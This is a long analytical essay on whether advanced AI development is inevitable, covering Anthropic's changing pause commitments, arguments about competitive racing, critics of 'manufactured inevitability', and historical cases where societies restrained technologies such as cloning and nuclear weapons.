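In its 2023 essay, Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. It made that commitment that September in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required it to pause if its models' abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that such commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

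Kaplan's explanation follows from the founding argument. If others will certainly build powerful AI, and Anthropic's presence cuts the risk from 0.20 to 0.15, then Anthropic stopping alone would raise the risk back to 0.20. By that reasoning, the promise was a mistake from the start unless it could influence other companies. It may have influenced them, because a company that promises to stop at a certain point gives its rivals a reason to take that point seriously. It also gives legislatures something to copy. Companies can avoid stopping alone by promising to pause only if the other leading developers do, but such a promise prevents nothing until the others make one too.

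Alongside the new policy, Anthropic published goals for its safety work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists one, set on 19 February, to develop an in-house method of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons by January 2027. The method was supposed to do at least as well as all the outside testers the company pays for reporting such weaknesses. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of success and finished early, in October. This is useful work, and outsiders can see whether the company met the goal. But a company that misses a goal can explain why and continue training, and the earlier promise was meant to prevent that.

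Anthropic has since moved back towards restraint. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Anthropic's October roadmap included plans for a policy on the pace of development and the release of dangerous models. On 30 November the company delayed its latest model by six weeks to improve security, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described the delay as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

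Nine months after giving up its promise to pause unilaterally, Anthropic held back a model's release on its own. This shows that a leading developer can tolerate at least a short delay, which is mild evidence against the idea that competition leaves companies no choice. However, delaying a release sets a company back much less than pausing training, because it can keep working on the unreleased model. Anthropic can also end the delay at any time, so its rivals cannot plan around it as they could around a binding commitment.

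### How acting on the premise helps to make it true

The founders treat the probability that others will build AI as independent of their own decision, like the chance of rain, even though some of those others may be making the same calculation.

Suppose five groups could each build powerful AI. Each would prefer that nobody did, but would build it if the others were going to. If all five expect the rest to build, all five build, and each can point to the other four as proof that it was right. If all five expect the rest to hold back, nobody builds. The two cases differ only in what the groups expect. Fisher and Severini made a similar point about belief in AGI. Amodei's remarks on self-fulfilling belief in doom may well apply to the belief that nobody can slow AI.

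At each stage of AI's recent history, people who worried about the technology had good reason to think that others were building it, and those others increasingly included people who shared their worries. Altman wanted OpenAI to exist because of Google. At OpenAI, several of Anthropic's future founders worked out scaling laws, which show that models improve predictably with more computing power and data. Anthropic recalled that they led the effort to train GPT-3, arguably the first modern large language model, partly because of those results. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google hurried out a competitor within months. Anthropic then became another leading developer, which OpenAI and Google could cite as a reason to keep going.

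Anthropic's defenders can point to its restraint in 2022. It trained the first version of Claude that spring and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. It began releasing Claude only after other public models had nearly caught up. The race started anyway, as the conditional claim predicts. However, OpenAI started the race, and OpenAI had itself begun as the careful alternative to Google.

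Fortune (2026) quoted Amodei comparing AI to a tsunami, "so close we can see it on the horizon". The comparison is poor because nobody builds a tsunami, and the magazine noted that Anthropic had helped produce the wave. Amodei also said that warning about risks was not in the company's commercial interest. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the objection that Anthropic helps drive AI development, since well-meaning founders can speed up a field as much as greedy ones. Critics such as d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, charge more harshly that the company's trillion-dollar stock market flotation and the pace of the technology are bringing catastrophe nearer. Amodei concedes part of this, writing in November that leading the industry gives Anthropic more influence over other companies, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

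The founders also have to estimate how much they will reduce the risk, and they are poorly placed to judge this because few founders expect their own company to be reckless. Altman thought somebody other than Google should be first, and Anthropic's founders thought they could do better than OpenAI. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 essay, Matuschak complained that the essay did not discuss the incentives of the founders, funders and employees, who would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. If the founders in the invented example slightly overestimate themselves, and would cut the risk only from 0.20 to 0.18, bringing powerful AI forward by one year would cancel the entire reduction.

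### Rivals, standards and the cost of staying out

The example of the five reluctant groups leaves out developers who are keen to build AI whatever anyone else does. One such developer is enough to make all the reluctant groups build it too. Barnett and colleagues want full automation as soon as possible, and many investors are not reluctant either. OpenAI, Google, xAI and several Chinese companies now train very capable models. If Anthropic closed, most of its engineers and customers would probably go to one of these companies.

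This is a strong reply for a company deciding whether to continue in 2026. It is weaker as a defence of founding Anthropic in 2021, when there were fewer serious rivals, and weaker still as a defence of founding OpenAI in 2015. The premise that others will build AI anyway has become more plausible over time, partly because earlier founders acted on it. But today's leading developers probably affect when AI is built much more than whether it is built, because rivals speed up to match whoever is in front. The reply about numerous rivals does not address this effect on timing.

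Amodei's answer is that a leading company can also prompt its rivals to improve, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that after a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is Amodei's own account, but there is public evidence that companies copy each other. OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic's scaling policy, and Google DeepMind published one the following May.

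Companies can also copy each other's concessions. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones, and Anthropic later cited its competitors when it dropped its promise to pause. Amodei acknowledged that a race to the top still works, though less powerfully, when the careful company is behind. A company in third place might have somewhat less influence and add much less to the pace of AI development. But Anthropic's leaders evidently doubt that such a company could raise enough money to study large models, since Askell and colleagues wrote that commercial success allows Anthropic to do its research and to affect policy and industry norms.

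The remaining reply is that staying out also does harm. Amodei mentioned that his father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure only a few years later. He wrote that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. These two harms arise in different situations. If others will build AI anyway, people will get most of the benefits without Anthropic, though perhaps later, and if no one else will build it, authoritarian powers won't have it either.

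Counting the benefits can change the decision a great deal, even with the same invented numbers. When others have a 0.7 chance of building powerful AI and the founders stay out, the chance that people get it without a catastrophe is 0.7 × 0.80, or 0.56. If the founders join and make it certain that powerful AI is built, that chance rises to 0.85, while the risk of catastrophe rises only from 0.14 to 0.15. Many people would accept that trade if the catastrophe were a very bad recession, but far fewer would if it were human extinction, because if nobody builds AI now, people are still alive and can build it later. Either way, founders who join for the benefits are building AI because they want it to exist, and they can no longer defend the decision by saying that somebody else would have built it.

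## The charge that companies and safety advocates both treat AI as settled

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic decided to build AI because they thought others would build it anyway. Several critics of the industry think that campaigners against the dangers of AI assume the same thing. In the critics' view, a company that promises to cure cancer and a campaigner who predicts human extinction, though they seem to be opponents, both tell the public that AGI is on its way and that those who understand it should decide what happens.

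### The critics' case

In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, wrote that AGI had become "the argument to end all other arguments". The institute argued that AGI is so abstract, and its promised powers so great, that it takes priority over every other goal. For example, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, dismissed AI's harm to the climate by saying that people are not set up to cooperate on climate change. On that reasoning, AGI has the best chance of solving the problem, and the world needs more data centres. Unlike a company that wants to build a dam, which has to say how much electricity it will produce, AGI's proponents don't have to say how much it will help the climate, or when. Almost any harm or expense can therefore look small next to the promised benefit.

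The institute also accused the people most vocal about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, of doing as much as anyone to speed up the industry. It argued that their warnings make flawed products look all-powerful, reinforce the idea that the United States must stay ahead of China, and reduce the debate to whether AI development should go faster or slower. That leaves little room for a nurse who wants a say in how a hospital uses AI, or for parents who object to facial recognition in classrooms.

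In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, called this process "the manufacture of inevitability". Like Dean, O'Sullivan thought that such talk attracts investors. It also draws researchers to the companies, because the future seems to be there, and leads governments to delay regulation so as not to handicap their own firms. These effects bring AGI closer, which seems to confirm the forecast. Vocabulary also makes AGI seem inevitable. Researchers use "alignment" for the task of making AI do what people want, and O'Sullivan pointed out that treating it as the central problem assumes that superhuman AI will exist and that the difficulty is technical rather than political.

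The most precise version of the charge is in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a September 2025 position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organization that investigates automated decisions. Müller and Spielkamp argued that people first treat AGI as a speculation with some probability, then as an assumption. That assumption then limits every other decision, when AGI should be "one policy outcome that may be promoted or avoided". People stop asking what kinds of AI they want and ask how to align superintelligence "given that it is coming".

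A ministry with £100 million to spend on AI could easily treat AGI as settled. If its officials assume AGI will arrive within ten years, they will discuss how to divide the money between alignment research and retraining workers. They might never discuss paying for inspectors who could help prevent AGI, even though nobody had argued against the idea.

### Power and arrival

Companies and safety advocates both believe that AGI is feasible and would be extremely powerful. This does not mean that both think it is bound to arrive. Villagers upstream of a planned dam may agree completely with its engineers about how much land it would flood, and oppose it for that reason, without treating its construction as settled.

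AI Now objected partly to the belief in AI's power, citing a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. This objection has weakened because AI models have become far more capable. Its objection to treating AGI's arrival as settled has held up better, because whether people can refuse AGI matters more if AGI is feasible.

The critics' claim about authority is harder to dismiss. If a danger is technical and urgent, governments need experts quickly, and many of the people who know most about the largest models work for the companies that train them. Officials may ask those companies what to test for and how much risk is acceptable. The companies can then present themselves as what O'Sullivan called "humanity's reluctant guardians". This could happen even if every campaigner wanted the opposite. Anthropic's founding argument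 fits the description well, because the danger of AI is its reason for favoring companies like Anthropic.

O'Sullivan's main evidence is what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The non-profit board that controlled the company dismissed Altman, saying he had not been candid with it. Most employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within days. Authority stayed with the people who had the money and the staff. But Microsoft's influence came from its funding and data centres, and it would probably have had just as much influence over a company that nobody thought dangerous. The episode shows that a board set up to protect the public can fail to restrain a company, but it is much weaker evidence that warnings about AI gave the company its power.

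### Determinism in three manifestos

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) looked for determinism on every side, including the critics' own. They compared one manifesto from each of three groups. For people worried about extinction, they chose *The Problem* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found and that has studied the dangers of superintelligence for two decades. For those who want AI to go faster, they chose *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the investor Marc Andreessen. For scholars who concentrate on present harms, such as surveillance and bias, they chose the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

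They asked the same questions about each text, covering its vision of the future, its view of society, the role it gives to science, and how much control it attributes to people. On control, they asked whether the text presents AI's development as inevitable or leaves "space for human agency in shaping its trajectory".

Oldenburg and Papyshev found determinism in all three. MIRI expects extinction unless governments stop superintelligence. Andreessen rejects technological determinism in theory but, on their reading, treats free markets as the only road to prosperity. DAIR expects AI to deepen existing inequalities unless communities resist. They also found fatalism among some critical scholars, whose work suggests that AI's harms are so deeply rooted in society that governing it is futile. This is a useful warning that people who attack one kind of inevitability can end up promoting another.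 But the charge of fatalism is in tension with their remark that the same school of thought favours regulation and influenced the European Union's AI Act.

The problem with the main finding is that MIRI and DAIR both describe what will happen unless people intervene, and both want their readers to do so. A doctor who says that an infection will kill a patient without antibiotics is not a fatalist. If "inevitable unless people act" counts as determinism, almost any urgent warning does. Oldenburg and Papyshev also describe DAIR as the only one of the three to centre on refusal, although the main way MIRI sees to avoid catastrophe is "to not build ASI [artificial superintelligence] at all".

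Oldenburg and Papyshev are more convincing when they argue that each text offers few options. MIRI presents a choice between a worldwide halt and extinction. A reader who accepts the danger but thinks such a halt is politically impossible has no option left, and may become as resigned as any determinist. No one knows how often this happens. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare one text from each group, and they acknowledge that they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers.

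### Safety advocates who reject inevitability

A few years earlier, the critics' charge would have applied to much of the safety community. In April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). Two months later he wrote that people could not simply decide against building AGI, because the chips were everywhere and the algorithms kept improving. He thought that if the leading developers all held back, weaker ones would soon be able to build it.

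In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, challenged this attitude from within the field. She saw a double standard in people who would work for fifteen years on designing a perfectly good superintelligence but thought it delusional to try to stop someone from building a bad one. Grace argued that slowing AI deserved the same ambition, though she did not claim it would be easy.

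Grace also suspected that people habitually treat every pressure as unlimited, so that "if stalling AI can't be forever, then it's essentially zero time". Someone who thinks this way will see no value in a two-year delay, even though researchers could use the time and relations between countries or public opinion might change. Grace replied to the idea of a fixed technological path by observing that the world "barely pursues any technologies". Most possible machines are useless, and caution has held back even some valuable technologies, such as nuclear power.

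Three months later, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not quickly agree to a pause. This is very close to the critics' own complaint about authority. But under the plan, the labs and independent experts would write safety rules together during the pause, outside experts would oversee them, and the public would have no direct part. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July.

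The public has a larger role in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025). Its signers want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely. The public could therefore keep the ban in place even if scientists were satisfied. Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton were among the first to sign, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute has since counted more than 134,000 signatures. But the proposed ban covers only superintelligence, so a person could sign the statement and still think nobody can stop AGI.

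Other safety advocates also deny that advanced AI is inevitable. In the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called the supposed inevitability of AGI and superintelligence "a choice masquerading as fate". The journalist Garrison Lovely argued the point at length in a 2025 Guardian article, *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course*. Lovely takes the risk of extinction seriously, but his political argument is much like O'Sullivan's. He wrote that people who argue AGI is inevitable are really saying "that the popular will shouldn't matter".

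Lovely accepted that nobody can rule out AGI over thousands of years, but thought it matters a great deal whether it takes five years or a hundred. One of Lovely's examples is GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Enough computing power to train it had existed for more than a decade before it was built, but people did not know whether it was worth doing. For GPT-4, that gap was only about two years on Barnett and colleagues' estimate. The two cases suggest that expectations strongly affect timing, and that developers leave fewer opportunities unused once they know what to look for. Lovely therefore looked to governments, which could limit just the training runs that cost more than $100 million.

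### Forecasts, warnings and advice

Safety advocates make several kinds of claim, and the charge does not fit them equally well:

- A dated forecast gives the chance that something will happen by a certain time.
- A conditional warning describes what would happen if anyone built a certain kind of AI.
- Preparatory advice assumes that companies will go on building AI and recommends what to do about it.

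Hinton said, in a remark that MIRI quotes, that he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within twenty years. That figure is the chance that someone builds AI capable of doing so, multiplied by the chance that such AI then does it. It could mean that someone is certain to build such AI and the AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity, or that the chance of building it is 20% and the chance that it then wipes out humanity is 50%. The forecast therefore doesn't imply that advanced AI is inevitable, though listeners may easily assume it does. Hinton's later signature on the call for a prohibition suggests that he thinks people could still stop. Forecasters could avoid the confusion by giving both probabilities.

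The title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional warning about superintelligence and does not predict that anyone will build it. A reader who is sure that somebody will build it can conclude that everyone will die, but one who thinks people can still choose has a very strong reason to stop it from being built, which is the conclusion Yudkowsky and Soares want. The book's online supplement answers "No" to the question "Is the situation hopeless?"

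*The Problem*, MIRI's shorter statement of the case, has the same structure. It puts the chance of extinction above 90%, but only "in the absence of an aggressive near-term policy response". It calls for governments to create an "off switch", which would involve tracking the relevant chips and confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites. It also denies that having the right people build superintelligence first would help. The charge about authority fails here as well, because a ban would take the decision away from the companies.

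Müller and Spielkamp nevertheless cite a 2023 article by Yudkowsky as an example of determinism with "a more pessimist tone". The article called for a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI development, which a determinist would have thought pointless. Yudkowsky's 2022 writing would have supported their charge better, although even then he allowed for one exception, a complete worldwide halt to progress in both chips and software. MIRI now proposes something close to that. Yudkowsky's view of the obstacles to a halt seems to have changed less than his willingness to ask people to overcome them.

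*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, is a good example of preparatory advice. In passages that Müller and Spielkamp quote, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the useful mental work AI models can do is growing more than twentyfold a year. They write that the trends behind this growth "must effectively grind to a halt" for life to go on as usual. They argue that people should start on some challenges now because these will arrive too early to be left to an aligned superintelligence, though they call that approach tempting.

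The charge fits these passages fairly well, because they present a halt as something that might happen to a trend rather than something people might bring about. The advice can still be sound. A family living beside a river can sensibly buy flood insurance while campaigning for a flood barrier, but there is a problem if the whole town buys insurance and nobody asks about the barrier. Müller and Spielkamp object partly to this overall balance, pointing to the $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research. But alignment research could also show that nobody knows how to align AI, which would strengthen the case for stopping.

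### Whether warnings make AI seem normal

Even a carefully worded warning might make advanced AI seem inevitable, as the critics fear. O'Sullivan argued that through constant repetition "speculative scenarios acquire the weight of destiny". Someone who has read a hundred articles about how superintelligence might kill people may forget that superintelligence itself is hypothetical. AI Now similarly invoked the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it.

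The history of the AI companies gives this charge some support, because safety advocates' warnings that superintelligence could transform the world reached some people who wanted to bring that about. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, by getting people interested in it and helping DeepMind find funding. Altman had a motive to embarrass a critic, but DeepMind's founders did meet an early investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organized.

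The evidence about the wider public is weaker. According to the introduction to a 2026 podcast from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, more than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter, "And then: we moved on." People began using AI at work, at school, and to plan their children's birthday parties. AI did become normal, but the products' convenience could explain that without the warnings.

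Safety advocates can also reply that people cannot refuse a danger until somebody has described it. The villagers upstream will not oppose a dam if they don't know it would flood their homes. Grace thought that good information could sometimes largely replace an agreement. Hardly anyone eats sand, for example, and this takes no treaty, because people know it would do them no good. If advanced AI would probably kill the people who built it, convincing them of this would give them a selfish reason not to build it.

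Grace used a game with invented payoffs to show how the incentive to build AI depends on the size of the danger. Two players have ten units each. Building AI costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. If AI carries no risk of disaster, each player does better by building, whatever the other does. If AI is certain to destroy everything both players have, neither has any reason to build.

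Grace then supposed that building carries a 50% chance of disaster. A player who builds alone now loses one unit on average, so it is better not to build if the other player won't. But if the other player does build, a player loses six units on average by joining in and ten by holding back. Each player should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do.

Ten units is a small loss to assign to extinction, as Grace acknowledged. If extinction means losing 100 units instead, a 10% risk is enough to produce the same pattern. A player that builds alone then loses two units on average, so each would hold back if it expected the other to. If it expected the other to build, it would build too, because it would lose 11 units by building and 19 by holding back. An account of the danger that convinces both players of the 10% risk could therefore persuade them to stop, but if it also convinces each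 that the other will build regardless, both will build.

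## Whether societies have refused powerful technologies

Grace's game depends on what each player expects the other to do, and people base such expectations partly on history. If no society has ever turned down a powerful technology, each side has good reason to expect the other to build AI. Barnett and colleagues read history roughly this way. Others, including Lovely, conclude from some of the same cases that people can refuse such technologies.

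### What counts as refusal

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, defines restraint more broadly, as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from deployment. The motive can be fear, cost or a quarrel between ministries.

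A test of inevitability should count as refusal only cases in which people could build something, stood to gain from it, decided not to build it, and kept to that decision. Airlines retired Concorde in 2003 because too few passengers would pay to fly on it, so its retirement was not a refusal. Limits and delays do not count either, such as a city closing its centre to cars or a laboratory stopping work for six months to improve its ventilation.

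Who refuses also matters. The strong inevitability claim is false if everyone able to build a technology can refuse it for good. If some states refuse while others go ahead, their refusal shows only that competition does not force everyone to build it.

By Barnett and colleagues' rule, people can refuse a technology only if it has good substitutes or its advantage would be slow to arrive.

### Cloning and recombinant DNA

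Scientists near Edinburgh produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. President Bill Clinton soon barred federal funding for human cloning, and many other governments banned the practice. Karpf recounts in *the myth of technological inevitability* how *Wired* magazine presented human cloning as certain over the next few years. The physicist Richard Seed wrote there in 1998, "If I don't do it, someone else will." In February 2001 the magazine's cover story predicted that somebody would clone a human within twelve months. Almost twenty-six years later, nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a human.

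International law contributed little to the refusal of human cloning. Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, describes how France and Germany asked the United Nations in 2001 for a binding treaty against reproductive cloning, which means bringing a cloned embryo to birth. Some states feared that such a treaty would implicitly approve of cloning embryos for medical research, while others wanted to do that research and would not accept a wider ban. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, considered a convention for four years and dropped the idea in 2011.

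National laws, funding rules and university ethics boards probably did more. Karpf points out that a secret university team would have had to lie to its ethics board for years, with every member risking their career. It took 277 attempts to produce Dolly, so the team would have taken that risk for a project that would probably fail.

The case fits the determinists' rule fairly well. A cloned child takes about twenty years to grow up, so a country that cloned people would see no quick benefit. Researchers kept the use that promised faster benefits. *Lessons Learned from Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* reports that several laboratories use the same technique to make human stem cells. But technical difficulty also made refusal easier. Dushyanthen (2026) reports in *30 years since Dolly the sheep was born* that cloning mammals is still inefficient and costly.

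Recombinant DNA work, in which biologists splice genes from one organism into another, had much more to offer. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to hold off on certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them.

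Lovely's article in the Guardian lists this pause among the times when humanity restrained a valuable technology. But the pause was only a delay, followed by limits on use, and by 1978 scientists had used the technique to make human insulin. Barnett and colleagues could say that their rule predicts this. The pause is harder to reconcile with the view that rivals cannot hold back together. Competing laboratories all stopped for several months, as far as anyone knows, though no law required it. It helped that there were few laboratories, that many of the scientists knew each other, and that they had scheduled a meeting at which the pause might end.

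### Biological and nuclear weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of biological weapons in war. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 governments agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling them. The convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The authorities blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

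AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023) counts biological weapons as a partial success, because the taboo against them is strong and no country openly has a programme. The case is a problem for both the determinists' rule and optimists. The United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons as an obvious substitute, yet the United States gave up its biological weapons while the Soviet Union built more. A substitute may make refusal possible, but it evidently does not determine whether a government will refuse.

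Barnett and colleagues regard nuclear weapons as a much better test, because nothing else is nearly as powerful. Many countries built them and kept stockpiling them despite international efforts to stop their spread, but far fewer did so than people expected. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. Nine have them today. According to the Verfassungsblog essay, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and most of those states gave up. Sweden abandoned its programme in the 1960s. South Africa built six bombs and had dismantled them by 1991.

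Lovely credits deliberate diplomacy, above all the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. A determinist can answer that American protection gave many of them, such as West Germany and Japan, some of what a bomb would have. That is a fair reply for allies, but it is weaker for Sweden, which was outside NATO, and it fails for South Africa, which had few allies left. South Africa's leaders gave up their bombs as the threats around them receded and they prepared to share power, and by then even such a powerful weapon was of little use to them.

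Nuclear restraint does not refute the strong claim, however, because nine states still have nuclear weapons. The states that gave up their programs were declining to join a group that already existed, and their restraint did not prevent the weapons from being invented.

The United States built the first atomic bombs in secret during a war, partly because it wrongly believed that Germany was ahead. Lovely quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who questions when, or even whether, anyone would have built an atomic bomb if the Americans had not done so during the war. Doubting that anyone would ever have built one seems too strong, since British and Soviet scientists were also interested, but a bomb could easily have come years later.

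The main attempt at joint control came in 1946, after Hiroshima. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have taken over dangerous atomic work, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union, already working on a bomb, rejected the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers have concluded from such failures that rivals will not think a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead. In the determinists' best example, therefore, the states capable of building the weapon never seriously tried to refuse it together before one of them had it.

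### Nuclear power and encryption

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear plants would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. According to AI Impacts, the share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. No reactor that American utilities began building after 1978 started up until 2023. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its plants, while France relied on nuclear power for most of its electricity.

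AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes much of the decline of American nuclear power to safety regulation, which it estimates raised construction costs tenfold. Regulation was probably not the whole cause, since utilities also faced high interest rates and slower growth in demand. The decline then reinforced itself, because engineers who build few plants have few chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and expensive plants attract few orders.

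This case fits the determinists' rule best, but coal and gas were good substitutes mainly for buyers. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list last updated in October 2023, estimates that countries that held back gave up $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and 1,000 to 10,000 lives. Voters and regulators accepted this considerable loss, knowingly or not.

Determinists cite the US government's attempt to control strong encryption in the 1990s as an example of failure. According to Barnett and colleagues, the government classified encryption as a munition, prosecuted developers and promoted the Clipper chip, which had a built-in way for the government to read messages. They say these efforts collapsed within five years as software spread over the internet. In the best-known case, however, the developer was not prosecuted. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP,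 was under criminal investigation for about three years before prosecutors dropped the matter in 1996.

The rule fits here too, since encryption was immediately useful and had no good substitute. But the government used strong encryption itself and wanted to keep it from foreigners, so it was not refusing the technology. Barnett and colleagues also cite Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, which smugglers defeated. Britain, too, wanted the technology for itself. Both examples show how hard it is to keep a useful technology from spreading once it exists, but they are much weaker evidence that people could not have declined to create it.

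### Two more hopeful readings

The determinists' rule fits the cases of cloning, nuclear power and encryption, but this is weaker evidence for the rule because Barnett and colleagues already knew how those cases had turned out. AI Impacts has investigated two other cases that fit the rule less well.

In a human challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to find out whether a vaccine works. AI Impacts estimates that such trials might have delivered covid vaccines more than a month sooner than the ordinary trials used instead, saving many thousands of lives and billions or trillions of dollars. Yet the first covid challenge trial happened only after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts suggests that this was partly because people blame regulators for approving something harmful but rarely for delaying something good.

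The other case is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts puts the possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at a thousandth of that. By the time of its 2023 study, opposition from scientists and campaigners had prevented even small experiments. Scientists had particular influence because they could make the subject taboo while it was still new. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.

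Barnett and colleagues could reply that nobody in these cases was strongly tempted. Pfizer would not have earned trillions of dollars by finishing its trials a month early, and no single country would collect most of the gains from a cooler planet. AI Impacts calls uncertainty about how tempted these actors were the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance. This matters for AI because companies expect to keep much of the value they create.

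Maas has a much longer but less thoroughly checked list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which Maas said needed further analysis. They include "death dust", radioactive material for use as a weapon, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned. They also include a plan by the physicist Edward Teller for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think".

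Some of these would not count as refusals. DARPA moved its money to more practical computing, which looks more like disappointment than restraint, and the United States had little use for Teller's bomb because it already had thousands of ordinary nuclear weapons. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation.

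The list is more useful as evidence of what causes restraint. Under the determinists' rule, only what a technology offers matters, but Maas found projects that ended because of treaty commitments, public pressure, worries about a country's standing and feuds inside governments. For centuries, inventors in England neglected mechanized sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned the machines. Verfassungsblog gives no odds for AI, and Maas was cautious about the prospects. Restraint was easier in the past when a project needed years of work with no profitable product along the way, or when one institution controlled it. Maas thought these conditions were weak or absent for AI.

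### Why the evidence is hard to read

Maas argues that people underestimate how often states have held back from powerful technologies, because restraint leaves less evidence. Histories of a war cover the weapons that were used, but the only record of a weapon that an official declined to fund may be a memo in a closed archive. People also misread the cases they do find, because a project that a government dropped out of fear can look, decades later, like one that would never have worked.

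The opposite bias is also possible, because a list of refusals can include schemes that nobody would have carried out anyway, such as digging canals with nuclear explosions. The best cases are those where people at the time had good reason to think the technology would work and some reason to want it. Abandoned nuclear weapons programmes meet both conditions, since several governments gave theirs up after others had shown that the bomb worked.

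Determinists often say that bans only delay a technology. In *The Futility of Prohibition*, published on The Technium, Kevin Kelly examined about 40 large-scale bans from the last thousand years. He found that few had lasted long and that recent ones were shorter, and concluded, "Prohibitions are in effect postponements." But his chart of their durations includes only bans that had already ended, so it could not have shown a permanent one.

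Leaving out the bans still in force also makes recent bans look shorter. On such a chart drawn in 2006, a ban that began in 1700 could appear with a length of up to 306 years, but one that began in 1990 could appear only if it had ended within 16. The chart would slope downwards even if bans were lasting as long as ever. The data are also uncertain. Kelly says Japan's shoguns outlawed the gun for a century, while Maas says 250 years.

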